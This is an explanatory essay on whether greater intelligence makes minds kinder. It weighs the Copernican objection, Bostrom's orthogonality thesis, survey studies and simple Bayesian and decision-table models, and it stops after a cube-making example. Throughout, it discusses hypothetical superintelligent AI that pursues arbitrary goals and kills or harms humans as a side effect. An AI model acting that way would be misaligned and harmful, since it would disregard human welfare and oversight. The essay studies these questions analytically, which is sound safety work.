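# Does Kindness Grow with Intelligence? The Claim and the Copernican Objection to It

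## What does it mean to say that smarter minds are kinder?

Many people expect a more intelligent mind to be a kinder one. This expectation appears in everyday talk about clever people, in science fiction about old and peaceful alien civilisations, and now in the debate over artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. There is also an opposite folk belief, seen in the figures of the evil genius and the ruthless high achiever. Whether either belief is right depends on what "intelligent" and "kind" mean, and on how strong the link between them is supposed to be.

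Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, presented the hopeful view in a column for Arab News on 1 October 2026. He asks whether intelligence "at its highest reaches" might favour cooperation, kindness and the reduction of suffering over domination. His evidence is his personal impression that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest. He suggests this might be because intelligent people are often better at taking another's perspective, think further ahead, and see that cruelty tends to come back on whoever practises it. He does not claim to know that a superintelligence would be like this, and he accepts that catastrophe remains possible. A blunter version of the idea is that an AI system's morals improve with its performance. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), describe this as an unspoken assumption and an apparent misconception.

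Rafizadeh mentions in passing that he is not using "intelligence" in its usual sense. This matters because if a person only counts as intelligent when she is also wise and considerate, then intelligent people are kind by definition, and we can't use the claim to predict what a machine that can out-plan every human would do. A usable definition has to leave kindness out, so intelligence here means the ability to predict the world and to find actions that achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses nearly the same notion in *The Superintelligent Will*, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

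### One customer, three motives

Suppose an elderly man has become forgetful and is terrified of dementia. He goes for help to a nurse at a private clinic, a con artist who sells a miracle cure for memory loss, and a shopkeeper who stocks vitamins. All three can see equally well that he is frightened and a little ashamed, and that he would pay almost anything to hear that he is fine.

The nurse annoys her manager by telling the man that the clinic's expensive scan would not help him, and she stays after her shift to find him a doctor who can help. The con artist signs him up for monthly deliveries and advises him not to worry his daughter with it. The shopkeeper talks him out of buying a useless supplement because the man buys his groceries there every week and talks to everyone on the street.

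All three have cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another being thinks and feels, with or without caring about it. They differ in their goals. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. For the nurse, the man's welfare is a final goal. The con artist wants the man's trust only to get his money (and probably wants the money for what it buys). The shopkeeper wants a satisfied customer because satisfied customers keep the shop open.

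Kindness here means having the welfare of other beings as a final goal, and caring about it enough to give something up for it. The nurse is kind in this sense. Compassion is kindness directed at suffering, as when she wants the man's fear relieved for his sake. If she is also glad when he tells her about a new grandchild, and gives up her lunch break to help him choose a present, that is kindness but not compassion, since nobody is suffering. The shopkeeper practises strategic cooperation, which means treating others well only because, and only as long as, it benefits oneself. On most days he behaves just as the nurse does, but if the man mentions that he is moving abroad tomorrow and no longer knows anybody in town, the shopkeeper has no reason left to refuse to sell him the useless pills.

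Most real shopkeepers also care about their customers to some degree, as the nurse cares about her patients. But the pure cases make it easier to see what extra intelligence does on its own. A cleverer nurse finds the right doctor sooner. A cleverer con artist tells better lies and picks victims whose daughters live further away. A cleverer shopkeeper judges more accurately whether honesty is profitable. Each gets better at pursuing what they already wanted. The con artist might even become an excellent moral philosopher, able to explain precisely what is wrong with fraud. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also separates moral reasoning from motivation in machines. He argues that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but it would still be up to its designers to specify its original motivations.

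The open question is whether greater intelligence also changes what a mind wants for its own sake. Part of Rafizadeh's case does not address that question. He suggests that a very intelligent system would find violence and domination inefficient or self-defeating. Perhaps it would, but a mind that gives up violence for that reason is acting out of self-interest, and will behave well only as long as violence stays inefficient.

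### Three claims of different strength

The claim that smarter minds are kinder may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The necessity claim is that every sufficiently intelligent mind is kind. That is, above some level of intelligence, the probability that a mind is kind equals 1, wherever the mind came from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, gives an example in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), an essay about his youthful opinions: "Surely, then, superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality." One counterexample would refute the claim, but only if that mind counts as sufficiently intelligent. A believer shown a brilliant and heartless fraudster can reply that the fraudster was not brilliant enough. Unless believers say where the threshold is, they can dismiss any human counterexample this way, and the dispute becomes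 whether an unkind mind of very high intelligence is possible.

A weaker position, the general tendency claim, is that across minds of all origins, more intelligence makes kindness more likely or stronger. Craig Kaplan, an entrepreneur who has built intelligent systems since the 1980s, said something close to this in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira: "The smarter an intelligent entity becomes, the more thoughtful it is." Kaplan expects a smart enough machine to see that killing everybody is not a good goal, just as people do not wipe out flowers merely because they can. Unlike the appeal to efficiency, this is a claim about goals. One brilliant con artist does not refute a tendency, just as one smoker who lives to 95 does not refute the claim that smoking shortens lives. Refuting it would require a representative sample of minds, of many origins and levels of intelligence, in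 which the more intelligent were no kinder than the rest. Nobody has such a sample, because the minds available for study either evolved on Earth or were trained by companies largely on human writing.

The conditional tendency claim is that smarter minds tend to be kinder within a group that shares a particular origin, such as humans, or AI systems trained on human text. This is the version that people can test, by measuring intelligence and kindness within the group. If the smarter members are no kinder, the claim is false for that group but remains open for others. Even some firm pessimists about AI accept a modest form of it for humans. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect. They regard this as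 a fact about humans that could have been otherwise, not as "an iron law of computer science".

The general and conditional claims are easy to confuse, but neither follows from the other. If evolved minds were all moderately intelligent and seldom kind, while machine minds were all highly intelligent and mostly kind, then intelligence would go with kindness across the two groups combined. Yet within each group, the more intelligent minds might be no kinder than the others, in which case the pattern would come entirely from the difference in origin. Conversely, kindness might rise with intelligence among humans because of something in their upbringing or brains, but not among minds that lack it.

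The Copernican objection starts from that last possibility. People once thought the Earth was the centre of the universe because they were standing on it. According to the objection, those who expect kindness from intelligence make a similar mistake when they assume that a feature of human minds is a feature of minds in general. Other minds may have other goals, and intelligence would only help them pursue those goals better. Rafizadeh makes a similar criticism of the pessimists, who he thinks project onto machines the hunger for dominance that scarcity and tribal conflict bred into humans. But his own evidence for kindness comes from the people he has met.

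### What hangs on the answer for AI

If the general tendency held strongly, making AI systems more capable would also make them safer. A company racing to build the most intelligent machine it could would also be doing safety work, and caution would mostly delay a benevolent system. If there is no such tendency, added capability makes a system better at pursuing whatever goals it has, and someone has to make sure separately that those goals are right.

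The strength of the tendency matters as much as its existence. If 99 out of 100 superintelligent systems were kind, the general tendency claim would easily be true, but the remaining system might still do harm that the others could not undo. The necessity claim is more reassuring, but only for systems above its threshold. A system could become dangerous before it was intelligent enough to be kind.

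If smarter minds tend to be kinder only under certain conditions, the practical question is which features of a mind's origin produce that tendency and whether engineers can reproduce them. Rafizadeh cites a proposal along these lines from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI. Hinton suggests that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it values human well-being as a mother values her child. This proposal is an awkward fit for a column about the kindness of high intelligence, since developers would have little need to engineer maternal care into a machine that was going to acquire it anyway.

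### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky now argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, but he once thought that something very smart "would automatically be nice", as he told Sam Harris in Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025). He had seen that humans became a bit smarter, a bit more powerful and a bit nicer over history, and he assumed these changes were reliably linked.

*My Childhood Death Spiral* contains a more personal reason. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines smart enough to improve themselves become smarter still. When someone asked how he knew that the result would be moral, he took the doubt as mere denial. He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and he thought a chimpanzee could not be taught the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in which two people would each gain by betraying the other, though both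 do better if neither does than if both do. His two reasons rest on human history and his own experience as a teenager. At most they support a tendency that holds under some conditions, but he drew a conclusion about every possible superintelligence.

By 1997 he had a more formal argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, and let *V(a)* be the value of an action *a* in that case. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero. The expected value of the action is then

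*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0

and the second term is the same for every action. It therefore drops out of any comparison, and one may choose as though life certainly had a meaning. Humans have failed to agree on what that meaning is, so the thing to do is to build a superintelligence that can find out. Anyone who warns that the machine would wipe out humanity must be saying either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right, in which case there can be nothing wrong with building the machine.

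The cancelling works, and Yudkowsky notes that it would also work with 100 in place of zero. But nothing in the formula implies that a machine that discovers what is right will also do it. Yudkowsky writes that he had assumed, without noticing, that "should" was a kind of pure compulsion that would bind any mind that derived it. In effect, he had assumed that a con artist who fully understood that fraud is wrong would give it up.

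He lost the belief over several years. He told Harris that he first had a small worry in 2001 and saw the problem as a big deal by about 2003. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he traces the break to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thinking. He already knew of two things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. The fictional effect was a third, and he saw that all three narrow the future to a small region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

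On this view, an AI consists of a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a utility function, which scores those outcomes. If the scores change and the model stays the same, the AI pursues different outcomes just as competently. He later concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have destroyed humanity for no purpose, by turning everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

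Yudkowsky wrote these recollections years after the events, and he warns that he is unsure of the order and even the years. They are good evidence of what he believed and why he stopped believing it. Whether he was right to stop depends on the picture of a mind that replaced his old one. A reader called Roko challenged that picture in the comments beneath the essay. He objected that not everything that deserves the name "mind" is an optimisation process of this kind, and that his own mind was not. The objection bears directly on kindness, because swapping the scores while keeping the model is simple in a machine that stores them separately, but if a mind mixes its knowledge with its wants, learning more might change the wants as well.

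Others have moved in the opposite direction. In a 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz, *Alignment with Awakening*, David Dalrymple, who used to run the Safeguarded AI research programme, discussed how his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe fell from 70% to 5%. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly over whether wisdom is convergent, that is, whether minds with different starting points arrive at the same wisdom as they improve.

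## Is expecting kindness from intelligence like putting humans at the centre of the universe?

Dalrymple's hope and Yudkowsky's fear both concern minds nobody has met. We have to predict such minds from the ones we know, and we know human minds best. *Solace*, an essay on superintelligence and goodness, starts from exceptionally gifted children, who supposedly tend to care a great deal about justice and other people. It then moves to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and ends by presenting intelligence as a guide to moral growth in both humans and machines.

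The Copernican objection is aimed at the step from the children to the machines. It goes like this:

1. Humans are intelligent and somewhat kind.
2. To us, the link between the two feels like part of what it is to have a mind.
3. It would feel that way to us whether or not the link held for other minds.
4. So the feeling is no evidence that the link holds for other minds.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to believe it in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. A human brain cannot simulate another brain neuron by neuron, so it predicts other people by putting itself in their place, which works well as long as the two brains are similar. Their example of how this goes wrong is old pulp magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a beautiful woman. The illustrators probably imagined being the alien and found the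 woman attractive, without noticing anything odd or having a theory of why a giant insect would want her.

Kindness can get into our idea of a smarter mind in the same way. Someone who tries to imagine being a thousand times more intelligent will probably imagine herself thinking very fast and still fond of her little brother. The mind she imagines is kind because she based it on her own.

In terms of probability, let *U* be the hypothesis that intelligence brings kindness in all minds, *H* the hypothesis that it does so only in humans, and *F* the feeling that the two belong together. If *F* is equally probable under both hypotheses, then

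P(*U* | *F*) / P(*H* | *F*) = P(*U*) / P(*H*)

Someone who put the odds of *U* against *H* at one to four before consulting her feelings should leave them unchanged afterwards.

The objection does not make *U* less likely either. Defenders of a moving Earth faced the complaint that we feel no motion, and they answered that a passenger below deck on a smoothly sailing ship feels none either. This removed a reason to think that the Earth stands still, but it did not show that the Earth moves. The Copernican objection likewise removes one reason to expect other minds to be kind, without giving any reason to expect them to be unkind. Someone who accepts all four steps can still expect machines to be kind if she has another argument for it.

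She might also reject step 3. Perhaps the link feels necessary because she has understood that it is, just as anyone who understands division can see that seven coins won't split evenly between two people. The philosopher David Pearce, for instance, thinks that a mind that understood enough would see that its own point of view has no special importance. But then the evidence for the link is the argument for impartiality, and the feeling adds nothing to it.

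### Tom and OmegaAI

Step 2 is a claim about human psychology, and Myers and Everett tested something close to it. They ran nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants, mainly British, and registered their plans in advance. In the five main studies, some people read about a man called Tom and others about an AI called OmegaAI. In one, 695 people read that Tom or OmegaAI had either extremely high or very low intelligence. They rated the intelligent versions as more moral, and the description accounted for about 11% of the variation in their ratings that other factors left unexplained. In another, 739 people read that Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, or that OmegaAI benefited from a breakthrough in machine learning. They gave higher moral ratings after the change than before it, and the rise was larger for OmegaAI.

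This might only mean that people expect a cleverer agent to know the rules better, and the con artist with the miracle cure shows that an agent can know the rules without following them. So in the later studies Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They then asked separately about moral competence (understanding norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, justifying an action) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). In a study of 362 people, extra intelligence raised the ratings of competence most, but it also raised the ratings of motivation, by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. In the last study, 365 people used a slider to show how a leap in intelligence would change each trait. They expected moral motivation to rise by similar amounts in the man and the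 machine.

In the slider study, participants expected the leap in intelligence to make both Tom and OmegaAI more trustworthy but also more dangerous. The results for danger varied between studies. In the 362-person study, the clever pill made Tom seem more dangerous, while the upgrade made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous. Perhaps people believe in both the evil genius and the kind one.

The studies are good evidence for step 2, at least among British people who read short descriptions online, but weaker evidence about where the feeling comes from. If people learned the link from humans and carried it over to machines, we would expect extra intelligence to improve Tom's ratings at least as much as OmegaAI's, but in two of the studies it improved them less. Myers and Everett suggest that people take basic decency for granted in a human but think a machine has to work it out. They also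 consider whether participants trusted the developers to make OmegaAI ethical, though the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. And they point to an earlier study by Koverola and colleagues that found the opposite effect when superhuman intelligence came from technology that enhances a human brain, with people associating it with immorality.

None of this shows whether the participants were right, because a belief can be widespread, come in large part from projection, and still be true.

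### If we are nothing special, are other minds like us?

Comparisons with Copernicus are common in writing about AI, but they are usually about human rank rather than kindness. Freud wrote in 1917 that science had dealt three blows to human self-love: Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we share ancestors with apes, and Freud himself found that the ego is not master in its own house. According to Mint's *AI versus German philosophers*, the philosopher Rüdiger Safranski now adds a fourth, that machines are taking away our claim to be special for our intelligence. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, also describe AI as the fourth such revolution.

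People who expect aliens and machines to be kind think that humans are much like other intelligent beings, which sounds like the Copernican view. Geocentrists thought the Earth was unlike anywhere else, so the comparison with them fits awkwardly.

In astronomy, the Copernican principle is the assumption that the Earth has no central or specially favoured position. *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (2024) extends it to biology. Life on Earth is a single data point, and mathematics alone does not justify extrapolating from it. But if our kind of life has no privileged status, the argument goes, it is a reasonable basis for discussing life elsewhere. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles applies similar thinking to minds, arguing that E.T. will be like Kim Kardashian. If other intelligent species generally resemble us, many of them are presumably also somewhat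 kind.

This reply has some force, but it leaves open how we are typical. Like the other planets, the Earth orbits the Sun, but it is unusual among them in having seas of water. Djorgovski (2026), in *Imagining the Alien*, describes how the Copernican revolution revived the idea of many inhabited worlds, and how people then imagined inhabitants for them. One claim was that humans with fur and bat-like wings lived on the Moon. Copernicus's followers were right that the Moon is a place rather like the Earth, but this told them nothing about who lived there.

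### How much can one kind species tell us?

We can work out how far the human case ought to move us. Let *s* be the share of intelligent species that are kind. Nobody knows *s*, so we describe our uncertainty with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, a standard way of spreading probability over the values from 0 to 1. It is convenient to think of *a* and *b* as imaginary past observations, as if we had already met *a* kind species and *b* unkind ones. The expected share is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). If we now meet one real species and it is kind, the expected share becomes

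(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

Take two people who both start by expecting 10% of intelligent species to be kind, and let humans be the one species they observe.

| Prior | Expected share before | After one kind species | After one unkind species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

After the same observation, the first person expects most species to be kind, while the second barely changes his estimate. The first person thinks that intelligent species are mostly alike in kindness and that probably hardly any are kind. She starts with a 62% probability that *s* is below 1%, and spreads the rest over all the larger shares. If *s* were below 1%, meeting a kind species straight away would be very unlikely, so the observation lowers that 62% to about 0.6%. The second person thinks of each species as rolling its own ten-sided die. He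 is already 95% sure that *s* lies between about 5% and 17%, so one more roll tells him very little.

Which of them is right depends on where kindness comes from. If something in the nature of intelligence produces it, intelligent species should be alike in this respect, and the human case is very informative. If it came from accidents of human ancestry, each species had its own accidents, and the human case is much less informative. But the two sides already disagree about where kindness comes from. The appeal to typicality can't settle that, because we have to take a position on it before we can decide how much we can learn from one typical species.

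The first person's conclusion also depends heavily on her opinion of humans. In a passage reproduced by The Marginalian (2012), Mark Twain called us incomparably the richest of the animals in intellect and incomparably the poorest in morals. If she agrees with Twain and counts humans as unkind, she ends at 0.05 instead of 0.55. Twain's verdict is too harsh under the definition used here, since plenty of people accept some loss to themselves for the sake of others. But humans are still hard to classify, because we run both hospices and factory farms.

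Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of If Anyone Builds It, that they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1% of the alien species we met cared about beings like us. They give this as an example of a disappointing result, not as their best estimate. They also made this judgement already knowing about humans, so we can't treat it as a prior and update it on humans again. We can instead ask what prior would lead to 1%. In this model, a person who counts humans as one ordinary kind species can only end at 1% if her prior was worth at least 99 imaginary observations. Nobody has met 99 alien species, so such confidence has to come from a theory about how kindness arises. Yudkowsky and Soares have one, in which human kindness depends heavily on the particular history of primates. They compare the idea that every mind must come to understand itself as humans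 do to the idea that every mind must have a sense of humour because all human minds have one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the human example more weight, as a reason to think that other minds might have at least a little kindness.

There is a further assumption in the calculation, which is that kind and unkind species are equally likely to be around to do it. Perhaps they are not. A species with powerful weapons and no concern for others might destroy itself before it produced any philosophers. Let *r* be the chance that an unkind species survives long enough to ask our question, divided by the chance that a kind one does. The probability that a species asking the question finds itself to be kind is then

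*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

If *r* is 1, the expression equals *s*, and the results in the table stand. If *r* is 0, only kind species survive to ask, and the expression equals 1 for any *s* above zero. Every species that asks will find that it is kind, whether kindness is common or extremely rare. Our own kindness then doesn't favour one value of *s* over another, so both people should stay at 0.10. If *r* is between 0 and 1, our kindness is still evidence, but weaker. When *r* is 0.1, for example, our kindness is less than twice as probable with a share of 90% as with a share of 10%, compared with nine times as probable without the filter.

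This is a selection effect, and astronomers face the same difficulty. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) contrasts the Copernican principle with the anthropic principle, on which our situation could be very special and still fit what we observe, because only unusual places contain observers. The reasoning requires a universe with many species. If only a handful ever arose, the fact that we are here to ask would suggest that kindness is not extremely rare. Nobody knows the value of *r*, and ruthless species may also be good at surviving. If there is a filter, it offers some reassurance about any aliens who live long enough to visit us, since they will have passed through it too, but none about a machine built by a surviving species, which will not have.

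Even without the filter, the arithmetic concerns how common kindness is, not whether it increases with intelligence. On a graph of kindness against intelligence, humans are a single point, and a line through that point could rise, fall or stay level. If humans score 5 for intelligence and 4 for kindness, a superintelligence that scores 50 for intelligence might score 40, 4 or 0 for kindness. Comparing more and less intelligent humans would add points, but all from the same species.

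A model of species also doesn't cover AI very well. Yudkowsky and Soares think human-like kindness is much more likely to be found in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI. Like us, aliens would at least have a history of natural selection, and probably of living in groups.

### The charge of projecting ruthlessness

People who fear superintelligent machines also have only human minds to go on, and may be projecting a different part of human nature. In *The Dawning of the Second Enlightenment*, Daushvili (2026) argues that humans struggle to imagine intelligence without hierarchy because we have spent centuries treating greater intelligence and wealth as a licence for greater authority. She says we are now horrified to think that something might outrank us on the same terms. Rafizadeh suggests that even the common assumption that power corrupts may be a projection from our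 own evolutionary past. Quillette (2024) published a similar criticism of Bostrom, whose writing did much to spread the fear. According to the article, doom seems highly likely if one accepts Bostrom's premises, but those premises are anthropomorphic, and doom becomes less likely once one disputes them.

The charge is fair against pessimists who expect a machine to hate its makers or want to be king, since those are suspiciously human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point in *If Anyone Builds It*, even when it means rejecting an argument for their own side. They don't think AIs will turn on us out of resentment at unpaid work, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness. They also warn against the opposite mistake, which they call mechanomorphism. This is expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine, for example by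 carrying on blindly with a task because it can't tell what its operators meant. They find both mistakes in *The Matrix*, where the machines are cold and logical but also disgusted by human emotion.

They expect indifference instead. A developer who drains a marsh to build houses has nothing against the frogs. Similarly, an AI might kill us as a side effect of pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with us. This does not require the AI to enjoy power or care about its rank, so the charge of projecting human rivalry does not apply. A critic would have to argue that pursuing goals and gathering the means to achieve them are themselves human peculiarities. That is much harder to believe, given how many animals and even bacteria do something similar. Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* makes the more radical argument that the terms people use for the inner lives of such minds are so ill-posed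 that sentences containing them can read coherently and mean nothing. If this is right, the problem affects hopeful claims about AI as much as fearful ones.

So projection may explain why some people expect a kind machine and others a ruthless one. Even if both expectations come from projection, the two outcomes aren't necessarily equally likely. A machine could also be neither kind nor hostile, and still kill us if we were in its way.

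Some people bring a different charge of human-centredness, about who matters. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, Yudkowsky and Soares recount how Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life-forms of the future. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it), who thinks it arrogant to suppose that our form should last for ever. Page and Sutton may be right that humans have no special claim on the future, but that would not tell us what a machine will want. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds of every kind, and expect a superintelligence built today to leave no room for strange alien civilisations either, because most possible minds do not value such variety. Calling this prediction speciesist does not answer it,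 though it needs more support than a count of possible minds, since engineers do not pick a mind at random from all the possible ones.

### Where is the telescope?

People abandoned geocentrism because of what they observed. Cambria and colleagues recount that Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter and saw Venus go through phases like the Moon's. The moons were a direct counterexample to the idea that everything in the heavens circles the Earth. The phases were stronger evidence against the old system, in which Venus always stayed roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so we should never see its face fully lit. Galileo saw it almost full, which meant that it passed behind the Sun. Cambria and colleagues call such observations irrefutable evidence that the Earth was not the centre. That goes a little too far, since the observations also fit Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the planets circled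 the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth.

Nobody has made comparable observations of minds. Rafizadeh notes that we have never seen intelligence at the level of a superintelligence, and we have not met any aliens. Anyone who dismisses the belief in kind machines as another geocentrism is therefore using a dispute that evidence settled to judge one that it has not yet settled. The comparison supports only the argument about the ship, that how things feel from inside cannot settle the question. That argument applies equally to a pessimist who says the question is already settled.

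We may not have to wait for aliens, however. Djorgovski remarks that in AI we have in effect created an alien intelligence on this planet, and chess provides an early example of the kind of observation that might be useful. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, said that no machine would ever beat him. He seems to have thought that chess at the highest level needed intuition and imagination, as it had in every human champion. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, which struck him as "a wonderful and extremely human move". It had found the move mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The next year it beat him in a match, and If Anyone Builds It notes that it did so without any passion for chess or wish to be the best at it. A trait that had always gone with the skill in humans turned out to be unnecessary for it.

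Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody had supposed that chess required kindness. An AI that could do almost anything a human can but had no concern for anyone would disprove the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind is kind, as Jupiter's moons disproved the claim that everything orbits the Earth. A highly capable AI that was truly kind would be much weaker evidence that intelligence brings kindness, because today's systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and may have picked up their kindness there.

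## Can a mind be highly intelligent and not care about others at all?

We may not need to build such a machine to learn whether one could exist. In 2012 Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. The name refers to lines at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where one can move along either axis without moving along the other. Bostrom puts intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and holds that a mind is possible at almost every point. One such mind is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, so if he is right, the necessity claim is false.

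"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. None of these exceptions supports the necessity claim, since indifference to other beings is not complicated.

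The thesis uses the narrow definition of intelligence given earlier, but some philosophers think rationality requires more than skilful planning. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a twinge next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be extremely good at planning, for example at getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays. The narrow definition doesn't make the thesis true by itself, because it could still turn out that nothing so good at planning could want only to count sand.

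The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If you believe you left the stove on, you will go home to turn it off only if you also want to keep your house from burning down. If Hume was right, a mind could know every fact about other people's suffering and do nothing about it. Many philosophers think he was wrong, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis might still be true. A strong enough desire might outweigh whatever motivation the beliefs supplied. A mind might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Or a machine might work so differently from us that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires. Bostrom does not prove that any of these is possible, but an opponent has to rule out all three.

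### Cubes for money and cubes for nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares give the main argument in *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They imagine a woman who has to sell microscopic titanium cubes to feed her children. She finds the cubes boring, but she learns metallurgy and haggles over the price of electricity because the cubes pay for dinner. All of this work serves to answer the question of what to do next to end up with the most cubes. A mind that could answer that question just as well, and whose answers directly controlled its actions, would make as many cubes as she does without being paid.

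Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's version of the argument, says that a mind that wants only to make cubes doesn't need curiosity to do research. Curiosity might lead a person to a better alloy, but a mind that is good at working out how to get cubes will do the research if it leads to more cubes. If we can see that it needs to study electromagnetism, so can the mind. Similarly, if aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would still eat, since people who starve make no paperclips.

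A more serious worry is that this style of argument proves too much. Among the many possible minds, some presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but we would not expect those minds to build spaceships, and wanting only cubes might be just as much of a handicap. Arbital answers that an odd preference does not spoil a mind's predictions the way an error in arithmetic does. A cube-maker who thinks that 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong amount of titanium, but wanting cubes for their own sake would not cause that mistake.

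The argument depends on the step that connects the calculation directly to action. The woman acts out of love for her children, and it is not obvious that we could remove the love and leave everything else working. The step does work for simple programs. If a programmer reverses the scores in a chess program, it plays to lose. The step also works for AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that accepts any reward signal and would need unlimited computing power to run. Arbital argues that anyone who still expects every mind to become kind must therefore claim that engineers can find an efficient version of such an agent that protects others, but not one that makes paperclips. That would be a strange fact about computing, though nobody has proved it false.

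Armstrong asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must hold that for some goal, such as making cubes, no efficient agent with that goal could exist in the real world. It follows that no human or alien society could build such an agent, however badly it wanted to, even with a million years and enormous resources. No training by reward or course of evolution could produce one either. A society highly motivated to make cubes could not make them effectively itself. Armstrong finds this last consequence especially hard to reconcile with what we know of human nature.

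He says himself that these consequences all follow from the first claim, so they are not separate arguments. The one about society is also weaker than it looks, because people who made cubes under threat of death would be trying to stay alive, which is a different final goal. But it is hard to believe the engineers would fail for a million years. For that to happen, every machine they built would have to stay below some threshold of intelligence or start caring about something else. A defender of the necessity claim has to say this about every goal that leaves out other beings, including sand, cubes and the decimals of pi.

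### The birds and the thirteen stones

One might still object that the cube-making mind is intelligent enough to notice that cubes are pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about birds that evolved to feel deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, meaning a number divisible only by 1 and itself. To them, thirteen stones are correct but nine are not, because nine is three times three. In an earlier version of the story, Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a species cares most about making correct heaps of pebbles but can't explain what makes a heap correct.

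In the story, a boy-bird cannot believe that intelligent aliens would live in incorrect nests forever. A girl-bird replies that the aliens would not disagree with them about thirteen. They could learn to work out which nests were correct, but would not care about the answer. We are in the same position as the aliens. Anyone with a calculator can work out that 91 stones is a mistake by the birds' standard, since 91 is 7 times 13, but few of us would count the stones in our own flower beds. According to If Anyone Builds It, a superintelligent cube-maker could relate to ethics in the same way, answering ethical questions correctly but continuing to make cubes.

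The story shows well how a standard can feel binding to those who have it and not matter to anyone else, but it doesn't show that kindness is such a standard. We find the birds funny because prime numbers of stones matter only to them. But a burnt hand matters to the person whose hand it is, and perhaps any mind that understood this would have a reason to care. That depends on whether there are moral truths that move whoever grasps them. The girl-bird also concedes that love and friendship are less peculiar than humour or nest rules, and may arise in quite a few evolved species.

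### What better planning does to a goal

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. Plan A makes 10 cubes and does 5 units of harm to others, and plan B makes 6 cubes and does no harm. An indifferent agent gives each plan one point per cube and ignores the harm. A considerate agent also subtracts two points per unit of harm, and a half-hearted agent subtracts one. A better planner then finds plan C, which makes 100 cubes and does 50 units of harm.

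| Plan | Cubes | Harm | Indifferent (cubes) | Half-hearted (cubes − harm) | Considerate (cubes − 2 × harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

With only A and B to choose from, the indifferent agent picks A and the considerate agent picks B. After C is discovered, the indifferent agent switches to it and does ten times as much harm, although it is no crueller than before. The considerate agent stays with B. Intelligence could help the considerate agent too. If its planner found a plan D that made 40 cubes and hurt nobody, it would switch to D, while the indifferent agent would stay with C.

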